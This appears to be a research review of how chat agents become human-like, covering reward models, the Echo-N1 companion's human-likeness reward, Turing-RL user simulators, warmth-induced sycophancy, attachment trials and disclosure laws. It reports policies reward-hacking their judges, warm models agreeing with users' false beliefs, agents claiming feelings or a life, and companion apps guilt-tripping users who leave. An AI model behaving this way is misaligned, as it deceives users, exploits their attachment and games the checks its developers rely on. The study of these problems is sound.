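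| Training of the model | Messages to a chat agent | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real messages | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then a reward for matching what the user said | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then a reward for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

The margins of error are about 5 or 6 points. A model indistinguishable from the user would score 50 percent, so a score of 57 percent means participants picked the imitation as the real message more often than they picked the real one. But they judged single messages and could not question the writer, which makes this test easier to pass than a live conversation.

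### How human-likeness arises by accident

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their count on four general-purpose models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four had similar profiles and used first-person pronouns and validated the user in more than half of their messages. In one example, a user says parties make them anxious and asks how the agent copes. The agent replies that deep breaths help and that it steps outside when things get overwhelming.

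The behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test with a single question would miss many of them. A message with such behaviours also tended to be followed by another message with them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the behaviours establish a pattern, although a conversation that stays on a personal topic would produce the same result. The researchers wrote the opening messages to draw out human-like replies, including a question about what the agent enjoyed most as a child, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

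Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the four companies' agents behave so similarly because post-training suppresses claims about family or childhood while encouraging friendliness. Cheng and colleagues also point to post-training, because chat agents' replies score higher on HumT than the web text used in pre-training. That comparison is weak evidence, since most web text isn't conversation. In one of their own experiments, preference training (DPO) on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 sound less human-like. So the direction of the effect seems to depend on which replies the raters preferred.

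The tests developers use to choose reward models can add their own bias. Cheng and colleagues found that in RewardBench's Chat section, which makes up a quarter of the overall score, the replies marked as better were significantly more human-like. In one case, a reply that starts with "Sure, I can help with that!" is marked as better than one that answers directly. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest Chat score may therefore select one that favours pleasantries. One of RewardBench's mathematics sections has the opposite bias, because "I" appears in 94 percent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones.

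### Whether users want it

Cheng and colleagues found that in all five preference datasets they examined, the preferred replies had lower HumT scores on average than the rejected replies to the same prompts. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of conversations, many about contested values, with 1,500 people in 75 countries. There, the ratio inside the HumT logarithm was about 4 percent lower for the preferred replies. Greetings were the only topic in PRISM where people seemed to prefer the more human-like reply, and that difference was not statistically significant. Age, gender, race and familiarity with language models didn't explain people's preferences.

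These gaps are small, and tone may not have caused them. In several of the sample pairs, the chatty reply comes from a weak model such as LLaMA 13B and the plain one from Claude or GPT-4, so people may have chosen the plain reply because it was a better answer. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the choices rather than people.

The researchers also used a method they call DumT to make a model's tone less human-like. They took 500 pairs from three of the datasets in which the preferred reply was also the less human-like one, and trained the same Llama model on them with DPO. The new model scored lower on HumT than both the original and the version trained on random pairs. Its overall RewardBench score was higher than the original's and about the same as the random-pair version's, but its score on the Chat section fell.

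Paid annotators then compared replies from DumT and the original model on 500 prompts where DumT's reply was noticeably less human-like. They preferred DumT's replies 40 percent of the time and the original's 36 percent, with the rest undecided. The margin of error was about 8 points, so the result suggests that a developer can reduce human-likeness without displeasing people much, but it doesn't show that people want a plainer tone. Some annotators liked the original for being friendly. Others found DumT more to the point, and one disliked an AI implying that it was sorry, since it doesn't feel things.

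In conversation logs, users appear to have a stronger preference for formality. In a random sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 84.5 percent favoured serious, formal and professional replies, 4.9 percent favoured casual, friendly and humorous ones, and 10.6 percent had no clear preference. They also found that 77.1 percent favoured structured replies, while 9.1 percent favoured a free-form, conversational style.

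A language model inferred these users' preferences from their conversations, without anyone asking the users directly. The results may therefore reflect the tone users wanted in the work rather than the tone they wanted from the agent. Someone who asks for a cover letter wants a formal letter, but might be happy for the agent to joke about job-hunting. The categories also combine qualities that don't always occur together, since a reply can be friendly without being humorous and serious without being formal. The figures are good evidence that most WildChat users came to get work done, but weaker evidence that they would dislike a warmer agent.

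People who use an agent for company may well have different preferences, and neither WildChat nor the five preference datasets focuses on them. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people favoured more empathetic language for emotional support, and Meta's heart-trained agent gained most of its extra hearts in conversations of this kind. Both findings suggest that users welcome warmth in these conversations, but neither shows that they want the agent to pretend to be human. An agent can tell a grieving user that their loss sounds very hard without adding that it lost its own mother last year.

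### Echo-N1: training a companion to pass as human

The Chinese company NatureSelect, which builds AI companions, made human-likeness an explicit reward. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a 32-billion-parameter model, starting from Qwen3. The model first learned from general data mixed with companion-style and role-play conversations, some of them between pairs of annotators who had chatted over four or five days. The company then applied reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for empathy and human-likeness. The human-likeness reward was 1 if a judge considered a reply more likely to be human than machine-made, and 0 otherwise.

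The company first used existing language models as judges. The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One reply repeats the question "Secular morality?", calls the user a hero and a light, and trails off into "you, you, you". According to Zhang and colleagues, people would easily recognise this as machine-made, but Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation cited the repetition and loss of control as signs of real emotion.

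Zhang and colleagues collected such replies as a test and trained two judges of their own. One reads only the reply, and the other also reads the conversation before it. To teach the second judge to check whether a reply fits the conversation, they replaced the last reply in some human conversations with a machine-written one, and swapped users' last messages between other conversations.

| Judge | Correct on ordinary test | Correct on replies that had fooled a judge |
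|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, without special training | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| NatureSelect's judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| NatureSelect's judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The existing models did no better than chance on the ordinary test. The company's own judges did far better, but this may be partly because they had learned to recognise the style of the company's annotators, who supplied the human examples.

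The judge that is given only the reply does clearly better on these figures, but when the company used it in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that did not follow the logic of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the judge that is also given the conversation, although it misses more than two-thirds of the replies that an earlier judge had missed. They report that it better balanced natural phrasing and coherence.

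The empathy reward raised a similar problem. A conventional reward model picked the better of two replies 98 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the company's own empathy judge. In training, the policy exploited the conventional model by writing longer and longer replies until it hit the length limit. In both cases, the judge with the higher test score was easier to exploit. The tests missed this because a fixed test contains only tricks that someone has already found.

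The human-likeness reward may have achieved little. On the human-likeness scale of CharacterEval, a public benchmark, Qwen3's score rose from 2.85 to 3.08 after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 3.12 after reinforcement learning. On the company's test of memory, consistency and common sense, the score fell from 45.5 to 29.1 percent after fine-tuning and recovered only to 34.6 percent after reinforcement learning.

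Echo-N1 improved much more at emotional support, succeeding in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the original model succeeded in none. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored those conversations, and the company had also used Gemini to write reference replies for training. The report includes no test with real users. It assumes that people increasingly want a companion but offers no evidence of how human they want it to be.

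### Why a judge of human-likeness is easy to game

A judge can't observe who wrote a reply. It has to rely on features that are more common in human writing, and a policy can add most of those features without writing a better reply. Suppose that, in the judge's training data, a missing capital letter is five times as common in human messages as in machine-written ones, a typo four times and a mention of a sister six times. A judge that starts from even odds and treats these cues as independent multiplies the ratios:

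$$\frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{machine})} = 1 \times 5 \times 4 \times 6 = 120$$

The judge now estimates a 99 percent chance that a reply with all three cues is human. "i asked my sisetr, she says its fine" would score well, even as an answer to a question about medicine. Once the policy adds such cues to every reply, they no longer distinguish people from machines, but a judge with fixed weights keeps rewarding them. Retraining the judge on the policy's latest replies would help, although training would then push the policy toward new cues.

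Rewarding human-likeness also has a deeper conflict with honesty, which a better judge can't remove. Suppose a user asks the agent whether it slept well. The truthful answer, that it doesn't sleep, gets no reward because it reveals that a machine wrote it, while "not really, the neighbours had a party" gets the full reward. The more reliably a judge detects machines, the more it penalises the truthful answer. The user could also believe the story about the party, whereas the strange speech about secular morality fooled only the judge.

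A developer who wants relaxed phrasing without false claims would have to penalise the claims separately. Ibrahim and colleagues have released classifiers that detect claims to have a body, a personal history or feelings, which could serve as a starting point. In their check against human labels, the classifiers' precision was above 85 percent for most behaviours. A model trained against the classifiers might still learn to phrase such claims in ways they miss.

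### Turing-RL and simulated users

Wang and colleagues reward human-likeness for a different purpose. Their method, Turing-RL, trains simulated users for testing chat agents. They start with Qwen3-8B, which first learns to imitate real messages. Reinforcement learning then repeats these steps:

1. The model reads some of a user's earlier messages, a short persona and the current conversation. It writes four candidates for the user's next message.
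2. A much larger Qwen model acts as the judge. It compares each candidate with the message the user really wrote, without being told which is which, and gives a score from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that the real message seems far more likely to be the user's, 4 means that the judge can't tell, and 7 means that the candidate seems far more likely.
3. The score $s$ becomes a reward, with everything above 5 counted as 5:

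$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

4. GRPO makes candidates that scored above the group's average more likely. A separate penalty discourages messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

In early experiments without this cap, Wang and colleagues saw the policy earn scores for seeming much more human than the actual person, which they regarded as reward hacking. With the cap, scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give the same reward of 0.67. But a score of 4 gives only 0.5, so the model still gains by moving from "can't tell" to "slightly more human than the human", an incentive that a cap at 4 would have removed.

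This may help explain why participants chose the trained model's chat messages 57 percent of the time. Real users also do things that look out of character. In one example, the real user abruptly changed the subject, while every model asked something related to the previous reply. A simulator that behaves more typically than real people do could pass a Turing test and still be a poor substitute for them in testing, because a chat agent also has to handle abrupt changes of subject.

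The Turing reward, given for passing as the user, made the model's messages harder to tell from real ones than plain imitation did, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a separate judge. Rewarding similar content did not, although both rewards produced messages that matched the users' content about equally well. People's choices supported the Turing reward's advantage for chat messages but not for Reddit comments, where the two rewards were statistically indistinguishable.

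### When the judge is looking for its own replies

A reward for being indistinguishable need not involve people at all. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) builds on Turing-RL, but its judge decides whether it wrote a reply itself. The student is a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge is DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger model. For a question $x$ and the student's answer $y$, the reward is

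$$r = \log P(\text{the judge attributes } y \text{ to itself} \mid x)$$

The student therefore learns to produce text that passes for DeepSeek's. Its accuracy rose on all four kinds of task, even though it was never given DeepSeek's answers or the correct ones.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 57.9% | 70.3% |
| School mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% |
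| Programming | 38.8% | 44.3% |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% |

The reward works because DeepSeek is usually right, so correct answers look more like DeepSeek's. In one test, making a correct answer wrong with a minimal edit, such as replacing the final number, changed the reward much more than adding a comment line did. Even when every program in a group was wrong, those that failed fewer checks tended to get higher rewards.

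Style still affected the outcome in one run. The judge, GPT-5 Mini, attributed 85 percent of the student's mathematics answers to itself before training, so the share had little room to rise. Training raised it to 88 percent, but measured accuracy fell by 22.7 points as the student drifted into an answer format that the marking program rejected.

These results do not show whether sounding human makes an agent more capable. An agent trained by imitation learns whatever features the judge can use to recognise the target. Those features are mostly correctness when the target is a strong model answering mathematics questions, but they include typos, slang and signs of a life outside the conversation when the target is a person chatting with a friend.

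### When imitating people is legitimate

Simulating users is the clearest legitimate reason to train a model to sound human. Only the chat agent under test receives the messages, so no person is deceived, and typos and vague requests make the test more realistic. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 play the user, it tended to write long, hedged messages that sounded like an assistant's, so special training helps. Role-play can also be legitimate if the user has asked for a character and knows a model is playing it.

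Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is well suited to impersonation and fraud. They recommend watermarks and better detectors of machine-written text. Detectors seem the weaker safeguard, because Turing-RL trains a model to defeat one. The researchers used data that was public or shared with consent, but people who post on Reddit have not agreed to let a model write in their name.

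Developers may not need to imitate particular people so closely. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only a persona, without the user's earlier messages, its messages were about as hard to tell from real ones as when it had those earlier messages. The personas still came from real users' messages. If invented personas worked as well, which the researchers did not test, developers could create realistic test users without copying any particular person.

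## What more human-like agents do to their users

Unlike the simulated users described above, chat agents write to people. A warm or human-like style can affect how accurate their answers are, how attached users become and what users believe about the agents. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review 21 such concerns in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, grouped by whether the harm mainly affects users' beliefs, their emotions, their control over their own decisions, judgements of moral status and responsibility, or institutions. They also note that few of the studies they reviewed varied human-like features directly, which makes it hard to tell what those features cause. A few recent experiments have varied them directly.

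### Warmth and wrong answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, informality and validation while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.

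The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests than the original models, whose error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also added sentences to the questions to express a feeling, an attitude towards the agent or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
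|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Deference towards the agent | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives a medical example. Most models call the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response". The increases of 10 to 30 points mentioned in the study's abstract overstate the average rise on plain questions.

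Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three models on replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The change in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The first version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), ran this control on only two models. Asking untrained models to be warm in the system prompt had effects similar to those of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

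### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment lacked a neutral control. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each of three versions. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, one made every reply warm, and one matched the tone to the subject. The table averages their results across the three models on the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also drew on.

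| Score (percent) | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| Trivia | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Medical questions | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50 | 46 | 55 | 70 |

Training on the original replies hurt performance as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the mismatch between chat logs and test questions.

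This is a serious objection, but the original replies are not a clean control either. They came from older versions of ChatGPT, and imitating those versions can make a newer model worse, as it did for Qwen3-4B in the self-distillation study. If rewriting removed some of the old replies' faults, the comparison understates the harm from warmth. Shi and colleagues also didn't report how these models responded to emotional messages, where Ibrahim and colleagues had found larger effects.

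The second experiment is more informative because GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and the 4,803 training examples resembled the tests. In one version every reply was warm, while in the other the tone matched the situation: direct for mathematics, firm for users seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On the test of honesty under pressure, the uniformly warm models scored 27, 22 and 55 percent, against 42, 51 and 62 percent for the models with matched tones. On medical questions and common misconceptions, the warm models did as well or slightly better. So warmth seems to harm accuracy little when someone asks a plain question, and more when something in the conversation pushes the model towards a false answer. The firm examples may also have taught the matched-tone models to disagree, so tone might not explain the whole difference.

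All of these models learned by imitation. Shi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for empathy. It became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. They ran this experiment only once and call the result preliminary.

Extra errors do more harm if users believe them, but there is less evidence that a human-like style makes users more trusting. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. In experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, faulty advice from an AI assistant made people's answers to reasoning problems less accurate, yet consulting the assistant made people more confident. Neither study varied how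 human the agent seemed, but trust in advice may depend more on how knowledgeable an agent sounds than on how human it sounds.

### A month with a friendlier agent

The best evidence on attachment comes from two trials by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector to vary a model's relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to some trait. Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens it.

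In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, ranging from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal subjects or UK policy. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones.

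| Outcome | Difference, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| How engaging the agent was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the agent | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the agent | +2.7 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the agent as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
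| Believing that AI is conscious | +4.9 |

The researchers compared warm agents with ones they had made deliberately cold, so the effects of a warm agent compared with an ordinary one are probably smaller. Most effects peaked at half strength, and the warmest version put some people off. Attachment was strongest at 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 had a strength of 0.28 on the same scale.

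In the first session, participants rated the warmer agents 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same weeks, participants became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warmer agents. A developer who collects ratings only after a first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm agent later and miss their growing attachment.

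Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as wanting the agent more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. Because the pattern depends on two noisy trends, some people would show it by chance, so the difference between groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that one extra person develops the pattern for every 23 who use a warm agent instead of a cold one. They estimate one extra person for every 11 who have emotional conversations with a warm agent instead of political ones with a cold agent.

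Discussing emotional subjects raised reliance by 8.6 points and comfort with disclosure by 6.7, each more than twice the effect of a warmer style. Comfort with disclosure averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, so people will probably confide in a plain agent too. Giving the agent a memory of past conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later. For them, the warmer style had no significant effect on belief in AI consciousness or the wish for companionship, with differences of 0.9 and 1.3 points. This suggests that the change in beliefs requires repeated contact. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation or the four-week trial, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons between styles.

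### Claims of feeling

Users who believe that an agent has feelings may also feel responsible for it. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about mental health and Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users believed that the chatbot had needs they had to meet, and occasionally put those needs before their own. The posts don't show how often this happens.

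Developers have trained general-purpose agents to deny having feelings, but the agents' ordinary replies can still suggest that they have them. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's models often answered direct questions about inner states with disclaimers, so the researchers also used role-play and indirect questions, such as which problems the model finds most engaging. Phrases like "I completely understand" appeared in ordinary replies without such prompting. A user who never asks whether the agent has feelings may therefore see many hints that it does and no denial.

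### Loneliness and heavy use

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a warmer agent made no measurable difference to mental health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, the difference between warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). On a measure of loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm over that period, but some people could have benefited while others were harmed.

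Participants who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. The emotional group did no worse than people who had only one conversation, while the political group seemed to do better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial.

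In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or play word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, according to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). If the two groups were equal in size, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed modest effects. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. People who most wanted to connect with others tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their human relationships, but these are correlations within the trial.

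Studies of heavy users look more worrying but are harder to interpret. Freire and colleagues cite research on 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Users with fewer friends and contacts offline were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. Using it this way was associated with lower wellbeing, particularly among people who used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. This may be because lonely people use companions more. To learn what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomise how much people talk to the same agent, which none of these studies did.

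Some products also encourage heavy use on purpose. In an audit described in the review of AI companions, five of six companion apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. In experiments, these messages kept people talking longer. Freire and colleagues point out that the sixth app, Flourish, didn't send them, so companion apps don't need such messages. The audit doesn't show whether the apps learned these messages from a reward or whether someone wrote them.

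### What a human-like style is good for

People enjoy talking to warmer agents, at least at first. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' mood after a conversation was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer versions than with the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. Shi and colleagues trained three models on warm rewrites. GPT-4o's ratings of the models' answers to mental health questions rose by 0.8 and 0.9 points for two of them, from about 3.5, and hardly changed for the third.

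Some evidence also suggests that chatbots provide short-term comfort. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and one in which people who saw chatbots as more human-like often reported better social health. Like the studies of heavy users, the second finding leaves the direction of causation unclear, because people who benefit from a chatbot may come to see it as more human.

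The case for human-like teachers and therapists is less well supported. Karami and colleagues list benefits such as easier access for children and older people, more participation in education, and better adherence to healthy habits, but they take these from earlier literature and do not test them. A successful trial of a therapy chatbot would not show that human-likeness helps unless it compared a human-like version with a plainer one that gave the same advice. Kirk and colleagues caution that they tested a general-purpose agent, so their null results may not apply to agents built for therapy.

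### Rewriting replies and matching tone to context

The most direct remedy is to remove human-like language from replies. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), 350 people rewrote replies from a sample of 700 to sound less human. At least one reader found human-like behaviour in about 80 percent of the replies. Some of it, such as "I'm sorry" or a claim to have a body, was easy to remove. But readers also saw signs of a mind in long, thorough answers and in words such as "maybe". Removing those would make replies less useful and hide the agent's uncertainty.

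Cheng and colleagues found that only five of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to agents' replies tested whether the changes made the agent seem less human. Small edits may have little effect. In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, described by Freire and colleagues, replacing "the system" with "I" didn't make people see an agent as more human overall. Removing "I" may therefore make replies somewhat less fluent for little benefit. The DumT experiment found no clear loss of approval from a plainer tone, so removing false claims of experience probably wouldn't lower approval much, but the experiment didn't measure attachment.

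Another option is for agents to be warm only where warmth helps. Shi and colleagues tried this with system prompts for GPT-4o-mini. Telling it to be warm everywhere lowered its trivia score from 73 to 62 percent, while telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried. But training the small Llama to match its tone to the subject lowered its coding score from 43 to 32 percent, and it usually scored lower for empathy than the model trained to be warm everywhere.

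Too much emphasis on accuracy can also make an agent cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved reassurance. At baseline, seven models withheld deserved reassurance in at most 5.5 percent of the reassurance conversations. Adding a system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven of the eight withheld deserved reassurance more often across all 500 conversations. About half of these new failures were severe.

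### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Disclosure is easy, and a clear label helps people who otherwise could not tell whether a person wrote a political message or whether an online friend is human. Disclosure does much less to prevent attachment. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had signed up to talk to an AI, yet many became attached to it. Freire and colleagues describe another study in which students spent a week learning to program Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Afterwards they felt closer to it and thought it more intelligent.

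Lawmakers have nonetheless relied heavily on disclosure. According to Freire and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers to make people aware from the start that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is clear from context. It also requires labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on some AI-generated content. California requires companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a person could mistake them for a human, and to repeat it for minors. New York requires AI companions to tell users that they are not talking to a human when an interaction starts (required at most once a day) and every three hours during continued use.

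People who talk to a companion for ten minutes a day, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, would never reach New York's three-hour reminder. They would see only the opening notice that the companion is an AI, which they already knew. Freire and colleagues argue that regulators should also look at practices that exploit attachment or discourage people from leaving. Regulators could, for example, prohibit apps from making users feel guilty for leaving, and check compliance by saying goodbye to the app and reading its reply.
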